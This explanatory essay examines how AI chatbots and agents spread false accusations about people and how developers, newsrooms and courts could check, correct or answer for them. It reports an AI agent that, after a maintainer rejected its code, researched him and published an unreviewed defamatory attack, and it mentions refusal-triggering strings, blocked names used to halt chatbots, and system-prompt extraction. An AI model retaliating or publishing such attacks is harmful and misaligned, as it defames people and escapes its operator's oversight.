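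The strongest objection to contacting the person first is that it reveals someone has asked about them. When a reporter calls, Tennick learns that a newspaper is interested in her. If a chatbot messaged her, she would learn that a private person was interested, and if she had just applied to do the bakery's books, she could easily guess who. Other users would have much more to fear from being identified, such as a woman who asks whether her new partner has a record of violence, or an employee who asks whether anyone else has accused the manager of harassment. Leaving out the user's name offers little protection when only one or two people would have a reason to ask.

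The message could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If the software sent it to the wrong Orla Tennick, or to an inbox she shares with colleagues, it would publish the accusation to a third party. If the model had invented the accusation, Tennick would have to answer a charge that no person had made.

### What could replace the phone call

A system can look for an answer the person has already given. Chatbots with web search can already do this, but whether they do depends on how the developer set them up. This approach works best for public figures. For example, a search could have found the explanation that Albert Reynolds gave the Irish parliament, which the *Sunday Times* left out. It can't help Tennick, who hasn't denied the fraud allegation because she doesn't know about it.

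The system must also be able to read the person's reply. In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. He wrote a detailed reply the same day. But he explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that his blog blocks AI tools from copying its pages and that he couldn't work out how to turn the block off. When he asked several chatbots to research the affair, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Two commenters suggested that people had filled the agent's pages with a string of text that makes Claude refuse to continue. If they are right, anyone could use the same trick to stop a chatbot from reading a true report.

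A person could also file a statement in advance. Tennick would prove her identity to the developer and state that she has practised in Millbrook since 2011, has no convictions, and is not the mortgage adviser from Easton who pleaded guilty in 2019. The system would have to check her statement before showing a damaging claim about anyone of that name. Tennick would answer once, the baker would get her reply without delay, and Tennick would not learn who had asked. This is a proposal, and no major chatbot appears to work this way.

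The register would put the burden on the wrong people, though, because Tennick would have to know it existed and give a company her identity documents to protect herself against that company's mistakes. The fraudster could also file a statement blaming the accountant. The system should therefore treat a filed statement as one person's word, useful mainly for details the software can check, such as a place of work or a professional registration.

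Agents can more easily ask the person first, because a blog post or a background report can usually wait. They can already send emails and post comments, so a developer would mainly have to add a rule and a waiting period. There is little sign that anyone has made this standard practice. The agent that attacked Shambaugh posted a link to the attack in a discussion he was following, and it could have asked for his side there beforehand.

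Such a request would need careful wording. When an agent is trying to get someone to accept its code, a message telling him what the agent is about to publish about him reads like blackmail. The request should name the person running the agent and make no demands. The agent would also need protection against instructions hidden in the reply.

Powerful people could use any of these substitutes to suppress true reports. A minister's office could file a denial of everything, and a company could answer each agent's enquiry with a lawyer's letter. If the system dropped an accusation whenever somebody objected, it would soon give only flattering accounts of people with good lawyers. A denial should instead make the system recheck its evidence, and the answer should include the denial whenever it includes the accusation. If the accusation comes from an anonymous post, a specific denial from Tennick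 that the system can verify is a good reason to leave the accusation out, but a bare denial changes very little when the accusation rests on a court judgment.

Under that rule, the risk from published denials and filed statements seems acceptable. Having an agent contact the person is riskier because it warns a guilty person that someone is looking into the matter. The agent should therefore set a deadline and proceed if the person doesn't reply by then. It should not contact the person if doing so could endanger the user or a source.

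### Apple's news alerts

None of this gets an editor to read the text. In December 2024 Apple launched a feature in the UK that used AI to group and summarise iPhone notifications. Within days, the BBC reported, it had produced an alert under the BBC's logo falsely claiming that Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) mentions two more false alerts under the same logo. One named Luke Littler the winner of the world darts final before it was played, and the other claimed that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The feature also summarised a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister as "Netanyahu arrested", according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2024), which credits Ken Schwencke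 with spotting the error.

The BBC complained in December. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. Critics objected that a label would not make the summaries accurate. In mid-January Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps and said those for other apps would appear in italics.

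The BBC's journalists had done their job in these cases, but the software then changed their words. Any approval the original headlines had received therefore did not cover what readers saw. Willison understood that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries. If so, no editor at either company could have read them before they appeared on the reader's screen.

### An attack on a volunteer

The trouble between Shambaugh and the agent began when Shambaugh rejected a change the agent had offered to make matplotlib's code run faster. The agent used a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun and also went by MJ Rathbun. Willison (2026) notes that the change answered a request labelled "Good first issue". The rejection was routine, because the project keeps such tasks for newcomers and requires a human to be involved in new contributions.

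The agent then published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog, accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. According to another post on the blog, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), the agent searched his record, found that the project had accepted a 25% speed improvement from him while rejecting its own 36% one, published what it called a "scathing blog post", and linked to it from the discussion of the rejected code. The attack attributed his decision to "ego and insecurity". An American court might treat some of that as opinion, but Shambaugh considers the attack defamatory and says it included obvious factual errors.

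The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. In the message Shambaugh published, the operator denied ordering the attack and wrote, "I did not review the blog post prior to it posting". When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's instructions called for strong opinions and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole". The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

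Nobody can verify the operator's account. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His best evidence is 59 hours of GitHub activity, day and night, with the attack published eight hours in. 404 Media was more sceptical in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, written before the operator came forward, and saw no way of knowing.

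The 20% scenario is more awkward for a rule about approval, because in that case a human did approve the text and that did not protect Shambaugh. An editor's approval protects people because the editor has standards to uphold and an employer who can be sued. An anonymous operator who enjoys the quarrel has little reason to withhold approval. Still, if the agent could only save drafts and the operator had to publish them, the operator could not claim to have known nothing about the text.

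### Invented quotations

On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica covered the attack and attributed several sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. He says nobody from the site contacted him. The site withdrew the article the same day. Two days later, its *Editor's Note* (2026) acknowledged that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations and called this "a serious failure of our standards". The editor-in-chief apologised to Shambaugh.

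One of the article's two writers took full responsibility. He said he was sick in bed with a fever and had used an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from the blog. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and then mistook a paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words. Shambaugh guesses that the software could not open his blog and made up something plausible. The reporter had lost his job by the end of the month, according to Dupré in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*.

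The invented sentences would have been hard to spot by reading the article. In one, Shambaugh supposedly said that communities built on volunteer effort will need new tools and norms, which is roughly what a person in his position might think. The error was obvious only to someone who looked for the words on his blog, as 404 Media's reporter did. Software can check every quotation in an article against its source, and an email to Shambaugh would also have exposed the error.

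### What newsrooms now require

Large news organisations now have written rules for AI, most of which rely on human review. In 2023 the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, told its journalists to treat anything a generative tool produced as "unvetted source material". It has since allowed more uses. AP's *Updates to generative AI standards* describes experiments with Spanish translations, summaries and headlines, all of which start from an AP journalist's story and go to another journalist or editor before release. By July 2026 staff could also use AI for early research and transcription, but not in place of checking facts or verifying sources. A journalist must review every output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). In October, *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (White, 2026) listed an announcement of updated standards.

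The BBC is stricter about news. Under rules that accompany its *Guidance* (2025), staff should not use generative AI directly to create news, current affairs or factual content, although the BBC may grant exemptions after a pilot. The BBC's *Section 3* makes a senior editorial figure accountable for each deployment of AI. But the BBC also expects that nobody will review some output, such as automatic subtitles for podcasts, and requires staff to tell the audience about it. Telling the audience may be enough when a subtitle contains a misheard word, but it would be a poor substitute for an editor's approval if the software had named the wrong man as a murder suspect.

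After the retraction, Ars Technica published its AI policy for readers, in a version dated 22 April 2026. The policy forbids journalists from using AI to generate, extract or summarise anything they then attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. Reporters must also tell their editors when they use AI tools on a story. These rules are better designed than a general instruction to review everything, because they prohibit the step that went wrong and give the editor a reason to check the story more closely.

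Many newsrooms have less than this. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes some where journalists use tools like ChatGPT without any formal policy, often because nobody has time to write one. *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), from the American journalism institute Poynter, would let a newsroom publish chatbot responses without prior human review if the tool has clear safeguards and editors monitor it regularly. That newsroom would have the same problem as OpenAI on a smaller scale, because its chatbot could make statements about people before an editor had checked them.

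### How much a reviewer would catch

Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC that firms cannot guarantee a model will never hallucinate "apart from human oversight". Talfan Davies, a BBC executive quoted by IBC, also thinks AI does not remove the need for oversight. Both are probably right that software alone isn't enough, but there is little direct evidence on how many AI errors human reviewers catch. The Ars Technica incident is a single case, and the publication's written policy already banned what happened. Specialists in the DeepFact study often misjudged claims in their own fields until they saw the AI agents' evidence.

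Reviewing 100,000 accusations a day at five minutes each would occupy about 1,040 people working eight-hour shifts. A large AI company could afford that, but if 750 of the accusations were false, as in the earlier illustration of chatbot errors, each reviewer would read 96 a day and see a false one less than once a day on average. People who approve nearly everything tend to stop looking closely. Five minutes is also too short to establish which Orla Tennick a court report describes, and at an hour per accusation the company would need 12,500 reviewers. It would make better use of reviewers by giving them a smaller queue of doubtful cases that software has already flagged, with the evidence attached.

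### Where someone could read it first

Prior review is not practical in a private chat, because even five minutes is a long time to wait for an answer, and a stranger would have to read what the baker had asked. But a company that sells background reports on job applicants could have a person check every criminal accusation before it sends the report, since its customers already expect to wait and the consequences for the applicant are serious.

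Google's software writes a new AI Overview for each search, but Google doesn't have to show it before someone has reviewed it. Most of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran produced no Overview, and users still got their links. Google could also withhold the Overview whenever a draft accuses someone of a crime, and have a reviewer approve a fixed text for names that many people look up. Few people search for Tennick, so in her case Google could leave the accusation out.

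An editor can approve a phone notification if the news organisation writes the short version before sending it. AP, for example, has its editors approve headlines that AI has suggested. If the phone rewrites the alert by itself, nobody can approve the new wording before it appears.

Agents that publish on the open web are the easiest to control because no reader is waiting for the post. The operator can set the software to hold any draft that makes a damaging claim about an identifiable person. If the agent that attacked Shambaugh had worked this way, its post would have stayed offline until the operator read it and decided to publish it.

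## How can a false statement be corrected after a model has made it?

If a newspaper wrongly reports that Orla Tennick went to prison, it can amend the online article and print a correction, which many of the original readers may see when they next read the paper. An AI company has no single text to correct. Even if it deletes the baker's chat, the model can repeat the accusation to someone else tomorrow, naming a different court and a longer prison sentence. The baker has already hired another accountant and has no reason to ask about Tennick again.

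### What retraction laws offer

Many American states have retraction laws, which reward publishers for correcting libels quickly. Georgia's law, reproduced in LegalFix's *Admissibility of evidence in libel action concerning correction and retraction*, lets a publisher avoid punitive damages by retracting the statement within seven days of a written demand, or in its next regular issue if that comes later. The retraction must appear in "as conspicuous and public a manner" as the original. The publisher then owes only actual damages, which the Digital Media Law Project's *Retraction Law in Georgia* takes to mean economic losses, not general harm to reputation. A plaintiff who never sent a written demand, such as Mark Walters, cannot get punitive damages either.

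Georgia's Supreme Court applied the law to the internet in 2002. The president of a waste-hauling company had sued over bulletin board postings without first demanding a retraction, and Internet Library's *Cannon v. Mathis* reports that he therefore lost his claim for punitive damages. According to the case notes in Justia's *2021 Georgia Code* (2021), the court gave "publication" the same broad meaning it has in defamation law generally, so an answer to the baker would count. North Carolina's law fits chatbots less well because, as the North Carolina Press Association explains, it requires notice to a newspaper, periodical or broadcast station.

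Two features of Georgia's approach are worth copying: a complaint sets a deadline, and the company gains something by acting before it. But these laws treat a publisher as finished once it has printed a retraction, and an AI company still has to stop its software from writing the libel again. To be as conspicuous as the original statement in a private chat, a retraction would presumably also have to reach the baker.

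### Blocking a name

In November 2024 people noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it reached the name David Mayer. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five more names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian whistleblower, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment scandal. A simple filter between the model and the user ended the chat with an error message when it detected one of the names. 404 Media reported that even asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left triggered the filter.

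The first block probably dates from April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements about Hood within the 28 days he had given it. Hood learned of them only because members of the public told him, according to Fortune (2023). The block on David Mayer was an error. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that OpenAI first said ChatGPT sometimes withholds information to protect people's privacy, and later said a tool had flagged the name by mistake. OpenAI lifted that block, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that others remained.

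A name block takes effect immediately and catches every accusation that uses the name. It also affects everyone who shares the name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who couldn't get ChatGPT to sort a class list because one pupil was called David Mayer. The block on Hood's name also hid the fact that he had exposed bribery. One engineer showed that a barely legible "David Mayer" in an image of an equation would end the chat, so a stranger could use a blocked name to stop ChatGPT from reading something.

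The blocks also did not apply to OpenAI's API, through which other companies use its models, so those companies' products could have kept repeating an accusation. Binns and Edwards add that a filter for an exact name misses other ways of referring to a person. Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner whom ChatGPT had described as dead, reported that OpenAI had responded to his complaint by filtering his name. He thought this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

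### Blocking the claim

A narrower filter would let the model write about Tennick but reject any draft that attributes a criminal record to her. The model could then still answer questions about her namesakes and state true facts about her. This filter is harder to build because the accusation can reappear as "did time", as a hint, in Portuguese, or with a new date, as it did for Wolf River Electric. The filter must also allow "I found no reliable report that Tennick has a conviction", which contains most of the same words, and an accurate answer about the Orla Tennick who did plead guilty.

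Binns and Edwards discuss a cheaper version, in which the developer uses the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every chat, to list the people who have complained. They expect this to help but not to be foolproof. It also risks leaking a list of false accusations, since users have often got chatbots to reveal their system prompts.

### Correcting what the model reads

If the accusation came from a web page, the developer can stop retrieving the page, ask the site to correct it, or attach a note to it. For Tennick, the note might read: "The Orla Tennick in this court report is a mortgage adviser from Easton, not the accountant in Millbrook." The software would add the note to the model's input whenever someone asked about either woman.

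Models follow such notes well. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen3, with the new fact in its input, correctly answered all the original and rephrased questions in a test set called FictBio. RippleCoT, another method that works through the model's input, scored 100% on the original questions and 99.4% on the rephrased ones in an "oracle" version. Its ordinary version scored 96.5% and 97.7%, presumably because it had to find the right fact for itself.

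The system's weak point is probably finding the note, since the baker might ask about "the accountant in Millbrook who went to prison" without giving a name. A note also has no effect on a copy of the model that runs without it. The developer has to word the note carefully, because an unprompted statement that "Tennick has denied claims that she is a fraudster" would tell the baker about an accusation she had never heard.

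### Editing the model

Knowledge editing changes the model's weights. In a common version, researchers find the layers that most affect how the model answers a question such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" They then calculate a small adjustment that makes the model answer "Horacio Coppola".

Papers on model editing used to report success rates of about 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods on questions that a Llama 2 model had answered incorrectly, and the edited model was right only 38.5% of the time on average. The earlier tests had fed the model the correct words as it wrote and cut its answer off at the correct length, so it had little chance to make mistakes. After 1,000 consecutive edits, average success fell to about 10%.

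Editing has improved since then. The 2026 work on background stories also trained Qwen3 on stories and multi-step questions about each new fact. The trained model answered 98.2% of the original FictBio questions and 97.1% of the rephrased ones correctly, almost as good as with a note. But editing a fact may not change the conclusions that depend on it. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that models usually adopted a new fact when asked about it directly but did much worse on multi-step questions. For example, an edited model might stop stating that Tennick went to prison but still advise the baker not to let her handle money.

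Edits also carry over poorly between languages. In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 in Chinese. The edits succeeded 63% of the time when they asked the model in Chinese and 20% in English. Making each edit in both languages brought the rates to 63% and 73%, so a developer can solve this by repeating each edit in every language that matters. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports that a newer method does better, with accuracy above 80% even across languages.

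The edit must then last through the developer's next update. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited models and then trained them further on unrelated tasks, in 254 configurations. In the worst case they highlight, the success rate of 1,000 edits to Llama 2 fell from 93% to 50%. With another editing method and an older model, GPT-J, the success rate fell only from 99.1% to 98.7%. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) found that freezing the edited layers during later training considerably improves retention. This doesn't help when the developer trains a new model from scratch, because the new model never had the edit.

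### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain text. The developer trains the model to give that text a low probability while keeping its other abilities. This suits a false newspaper report that the model has memorised better than a criminal conviction that the model has made up, because in the second case there is no source document to unlearn.

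Forgetting, too, is often limited to the wording or language the developer used. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested this across 174 combinations of language and script. One standard method, RMU, removed facts completely in the language used for unlearning, but it removed at least 90% of the model's access to them in only 18% of the other languages. Another method, GradDiff, reached that level in 71%. In one case, they used Hindi questions in Latin letters to remove a fact about a fictional author. The model's probability for the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in ordinary Hindi script. Unlearning in every language at once did more damage to things the model was supposed to keep.

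*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that shifting a model's internal signals in one direction, with no further training, brought back much of the "forgotten" knowledge. It concludes that unlearning suppresses knowledge without fully erasing it. Suppression may be enough to protect Tennick's reputation, because the baker would never try to recover the accusation this way, and a specialist who did would know it had been suppressed. Suppression would not satisfy noyb, the privacy group that wants the false information removed from the model itself.

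The number of deletion requests is another obstacle. Binns and Edwards note that Google handled about three million requests in the first five years of the right to be forgotten, and they expect a model's performance to suffer badly if people make even hundreds of thousands. One person's request can also undo another's protection. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a model that reproduces someone's personal information after the company has processed the deletion requests and published the final version.

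Retraining without the offending text is the most thorough remedy, but it is far too slow and expensive to use for one complaint. It makes more sense to keep a list of corrections and apply it to the next model's training text. Even this may not help Tennick, because if the model invented her conviction when its training text contained almost nothing about her, removing that text could make its guesses worse. Training the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks information would help her more.

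For a single complaint, the best repair at present is a claim filter together with a note. Both take effect quickly, the developer can reverse them if they turn out to be wrong, and they can be kept when the model changes, as long as somebody remembers to connect them to the new one.

### Where to complain

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how to ask for the removal of information that is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. The person does not need an account but must give the details that appear in ChatGPT's answers, links to the chats, precise reasons and proof of identity. Tennick would have trouble providing the links, since the chat belongs to the baker. Supporting her reasons would also be difficult. OpenAI decides from the evidence people send and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts", so she would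 have to prove that she has no conviction, even though ChatGPT had no evidence of one.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) commits the company only to considering correction requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". ConductAtlas' *Provision record* shows that OpenAI also invited correction requests in its policy for the rest of the world in March 2026. A successful request affects ChatGPT's answers but not search engines or other websites.

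Google refers people to an online form, as the Munich publishers found when they emailed the company. In 2025, Meta asked people to provide the prompt and evidence of the response when using its form for personal information in its AI's answers. Anthropic promised in its privacy policy at that time to make a reasonable effort to correct false personal data in Claude's answers, but warned that this might not be feasible. People can send correction requests to xAI's privacy team.

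The published figures provide little information about how companies handle false accusations. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) counts 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024, of which OpenAI completed 75,560 at least in part, in under 72 hours on average. This completion rate of almost 99% may not reflect how OpenAI handles false accusations, because the company does not separate disputes about them from requests to fix a user's own account details. The only reason it gives for refusing a request is that it could not verify an account. xAI reports that its privacy team received no correction requests in 2025, but it counts only people who identified themselves as Californians. OpenAI also reports on notices of illegal content under EU law. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that it sorts these notices by what the sender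 alleged, and that it closed some after finding no violation. None of these figures shows whether a model repeated a false statement after it was corrected.

### A correction from start to finish

Suppose the baker shows the answer to a friend of Tennick's, and Tennick complains. A good process would accept her screenshot, or just her description, through one form for all the company's products. Staff can then ask the model the baker's question in several versions and count how often the accusation appears. They need this count because a clean test after the repair is little evidence that it worked if the same prompts never produced the accusation before.

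The company should start verifying the complaint by checking its own evidence. If the model had no source, the company should remove the accusation without asking Tennick to prove anything beyond her identity. If the source is the court report, staff can check whether it is about her. If verification takes more than a day or two, the company can withhold the accusation until it is finished, at least for a private person. The correction should then cover the chatbot, the search summaries, the API and any older models still in use.

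Next comes the test of whether the repair worked. Suppose the accusation still recurs in 1% of answers. The chance that one answer is clean is then 0.99, and the chance that n independent answers are all clean is 0.99ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the tester needs this chance to be under 5%:

0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So 299 clean answers, with no recurrence, are enough. The same formula gives the other rows.

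| Clean answers, no recurrence | Recurrence rate the test rules out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% or more |
| 100 | 3% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

If the accusation turns up even once, the developer should improve the repair and start again with new prompts. Running more tests until 299 in a row are clean would make the result look better than it is. If whoever marks the answers missed 14% of recurrences, GPT-6 Astra's miss rate on one benchmark, the developer would need 347 clean answers instead of 299.

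The calculation also assumes that the prompts resemble what people really ask. Asking the baker's question 299 times tests only that question. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, recommend three levels of testing: the original prompts, then paraphrases and translations, then deliberate attempts to get the information out. In their experiment, after they removed facts from Llama 3 in English, the model passed the test in English, Spanish and Italian but failed it in Hindi script. Skow and colleagues found that rewording a question with a different modal verb, such as "could" or "might", was the paraphrase most likely to bring a fact back.

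An average can hide such a gap. If one prompt in 200 is in Hindi and the model repeats the accusation in response to every Hindi prompt, the overall failure rate is only 0.5%, and the repair has about a 22% chance of passing. The developer should therefore run a separate set of 299 prompts for each important language and product, with web search both on and off, and repeat the tests after every new model and after large batches of corrections about other people. This takes little work, since the software can generate and mark the answers.

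Some prompts must check that the model still gives correct answers, because a name block would pass the recurrence test just by keeping the chatbot from mentioning Tennick. The model should still be able to say where she works and that a mortgage adviser with the same name pleaded guilty.

Even a rate below 1% can leave many false answers about a famous person. If 100,000 people ask about a senator, up to 1,000 could still see the accusation, so the target should be stricter for people many users ask about.

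The baker still believes that Tennick is a criminal. OpenAI keeps most chats until the user deletes them, so it could search for answers that contained the accusation and add a correction to those chats. The message should be brief: "An earlier answer stated that the accountant Orla Tennick had a fraud conviction. This was false." None of the five companies appears to promise to make such corrections.

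Searching private chats for a name is intrusive, and a careless search could send the correction to someone who had asked about the other Orla Tennick. Software could do the matching without showing any chat to staff, and it should send nothing when it can't determine which woman the answer was about. It also shouldn't reveal to Tennick who had asked. Many people who see a search summary are not logged in, so Google could instead show a correction for a few weeks to anyone who repeats the search. It should do this only if Tennick agrees, because she may prefer no notice to one that repeats the charge.

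Finally, the company should publish a log of corrections. Unlike a newspaper correction, the log should not name private people, because a searchable list of false accusations against them would harm them again. An entry could read "false fraud conviction attributed to an accountant" and give the products affected, the dates of the complaint and the repair, and the test results. Researchers could then see how long repairs take and how often they fail.

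### People who want true facts removed

The mortgage adviser from Easton also wants chatbots to stop mentioning her conviction. She could claim it is someone else's, or pose as the accountant. A company has little reason to resist her, since it loses almost nothing by removing one true fact, while a dispute would take up staff time and might lead to a lawsuit. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* describes ChatGPT's name blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats.

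OpenAI protects against this to some extent by asking for identification and considering whether the person has a public role, whether the information helps users assess someone's professional services, and how a criminal case ended. These criteria are sensible, since a fraud conviction would matter to anyone choosing a mortgage adviser. But OpenAI uses the same form for claims that information is false and claims that it is old or irrelevant, and it should decide the two separately. It needs evidence to decide whether Tennick has a conviction, but it has to weigh the public interest to decide whether a ten-year-old conviction should still appear, and German and American editors would disagree about that.

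The company can limit abuse of corrections by removing only the claim it has found to be false, since someone who complains dishonestly then gains much less than they would from a name block. For a claim that rests on a court record or a newspaper investigation, the company should ask for evidence that the source is wrong and invite the publisher to respond before it acts. It can add the person's denial while it waits. A politician's supporters might send hundreds of complaints about the same report, but the number of complaints should not affect the company's decision.

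Someone should also review the decisions afterwards. An outside auditor could check a random sample of granted requests each year for accurate statements that should not have been removed. Journalists and other users should be able to appeal against a removal, and a correction obtained with forged documents should be reversed.

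## Should AI developers be held to an editor's standard of care?

AI developers could take most of the precautions described so far, such as checking an accusation before a user sees it and testing a correction after making it. A newspaper that prints a damaging claim without checking it may lose a lawsuit. Scholars, companies and campaigners disagree about whether a developer should face the same risk, and they have proposed four main rules.

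### Four rules

The strictest rule treats a chatbot's sentence as the company's own statement. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) argues that liability lies "squarely with the AI company" because the program composes its text instead of quoting a website, and readers trust the text because they trust the company. Under this rule, the baker who believed the accusation against Orla Tennick would owe her nothing. In its purest form, the rule would hold even a careful company liable. American law rarely allows this. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, the law scholar Eugene Volokh notes that strict liability is possible for statements on purely private matters, but that almost all states require negligence even there.

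A second rule judges the company by how it designed the system, as courts judge a carmaker by how it designed its brakes. Brown applies product liability to chatbots in this way in *Bots Behaving Badly*. Volokh makes the same comparison, and would have the claimant identify a better design that the company could reasonably have used. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he suggests that the software could leave out quotation marks if it often invents quotations, or recheck any draft that seems to accuse someone. When Volokh asked ChatGPT for law professors convicted of crimes, it named one who had supposedly faced allegations of plagiarism, then withdrew the claim when he asked for more detail. The developer could have had the software make that second request automatically before showing the first answer.

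Henderson and colleagues would go further and disregard what anyone at the company knew or intended. A developer would be liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing false statements, and a developer that had used them would have a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits. Their suggested practices include a complaints process and a ban on purely generative tools in products that claim to find things on the internet. The proposal's weakness is that somebody must decide which practices are standard. If the big developers decide, and none of them checks accusations, the safe harbour will protect them all.

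Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose a duty to the public instead. Developers would have to minimise "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers with subtle errors, and report openly on how they do it. This duty would not depend on a victim finding out, which would suit Tennick. But they distinguish careless speech from libel, and one of their main remedies, drawing on a wider range of sources, would do little for someone almost nobody has written about.

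Under the third rule, responsibility begins when someone tells the company about a falsehood. Volokh compares the company to a bookshop, which is liable for a libel in a book it sells once it knows, or has reason to know, that the libel is there. He would impose this duty in addition to the one about design, but others would impose only this one. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) would hold a developer liable only if the developer had received detailed notice and failed to act, and the person had suffered actual harm.

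Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, propose a similar rule with conditions. The law would treat developers as distributors of information if they warned users how common hallucinations are and kept search records for a limited time so that victims could prove their case. Lidsky's view may carry particular weight because, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech Unmuted* (2025), she is one of the scholars drafting the new Restatement on defamation, the successor to the summary that American judges often follow.

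The most lenient rule treats a chatbot as a tool with a warning on it. OpenAI defended itself against Mark Walters partly on this ground, and Google has argued much the same against James Keene. Henderson and colleagues cite the law professor Orin Kerr for the view that anyone who has used ChatGPT a few times should realise that it gets facts wrong. Under this rule, the user would have to verify the answer and would be the one at fault for passing on a falsehood. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) expects some plaintiffs to sue the person who wrote the prompt or republished the answer.

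A good argument for putting the duty on users is that only they know what an answer is for. A developer can't tell whether the baker is just curious or about to hire someone. But the baker has little reason to check the answer, because Tennick bears most of the loss if it is wrong.

| Rule | Before Tennick complains | After she complains |
|---|---|---|
| Full responsibility | The company is liable | The company is liable |
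| Careless design | Liable if a reasonable design would have prevented the accusation | The same, and ignoring her is further evidence of carelessness |
| Notice | Not liable | Liable if it fails to act |
| Tool with a warning | Not liable if the warning was clear | Probably not liable while the warning remains clear |

### Whose words are they?

The law professor Dan Burk questions whether a chatbot's answer is a statement. In the passage that Binns and Edwards quote from his article *Asemic Defamation, or, the Death of the AI Speaker*, he argues that a model's text has only the meaning a reader gives it, which would mean that nobody has asserted anything about Tennick.

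The argument may be right about language models, but it is a poor guide to libel, which depends on what a reasonable reader would understand. The baker understood that Tennick was a criminal. Binns and Edwards add that it would be hard to protect automated text as valuable speech while denying that it can damage a reputation. Some advocates want that protection. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies partly on the public's right to receive information, which doesn't require a human speaker. Volokh agrees that AI output deserves as much protection as *The New York Times*, but points out that the *Times* can still be sued for libel.

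Salib takes a position between these. He argues that a chatbot's answer is no more its developer's speech than a child's words are a parent's, because developers build chatbots to produce almost anything, including ideas the developers have never considered. But developers, unlike parents, sell the answers as a research service. Courts have also attributed words to legal persons, and Grimmelmann observes in *The Defamation Machine* that if the law can treat corporations as human enough to commit defamation, it need not wait for philosophers to settle whether a machine can mean or know something.

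Judges have faced a similar dispute about search engines. In the English case about snippets that put "scam" next to a training company's name, the judge held that Google was not a publisher even after it received a complaint, largely because no human had reviewed the text. Binns and Edwards doubt that courts would accept this reasoning today. An Australian court rejected it on the ground that search engines work exactly as their owners intend, and the English Court of Appeal later accepted that Google could become a publisher of material on its automated blogging service once it had notice.

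### One reader, in private

A libel needs only one reader besides its subject, so a private answer can be libelous. What the reader asked for also matters. Henderson and colleagues imagine four requests about a man called Brian Lee. If a user asks who Lee is or what crimes he has committed, and the chatbot invents a robbery, it has made a false factual claim. If the user asks for a story about a robber called Brian Lee, the result is fiction, and a user who posts it as fact is responsible for that. A request for evidence that Lee committed a robbery on a particular night is harder to classify, since the user may want fiction or facts. The baker's question about Tennick was plainly a request for facts.

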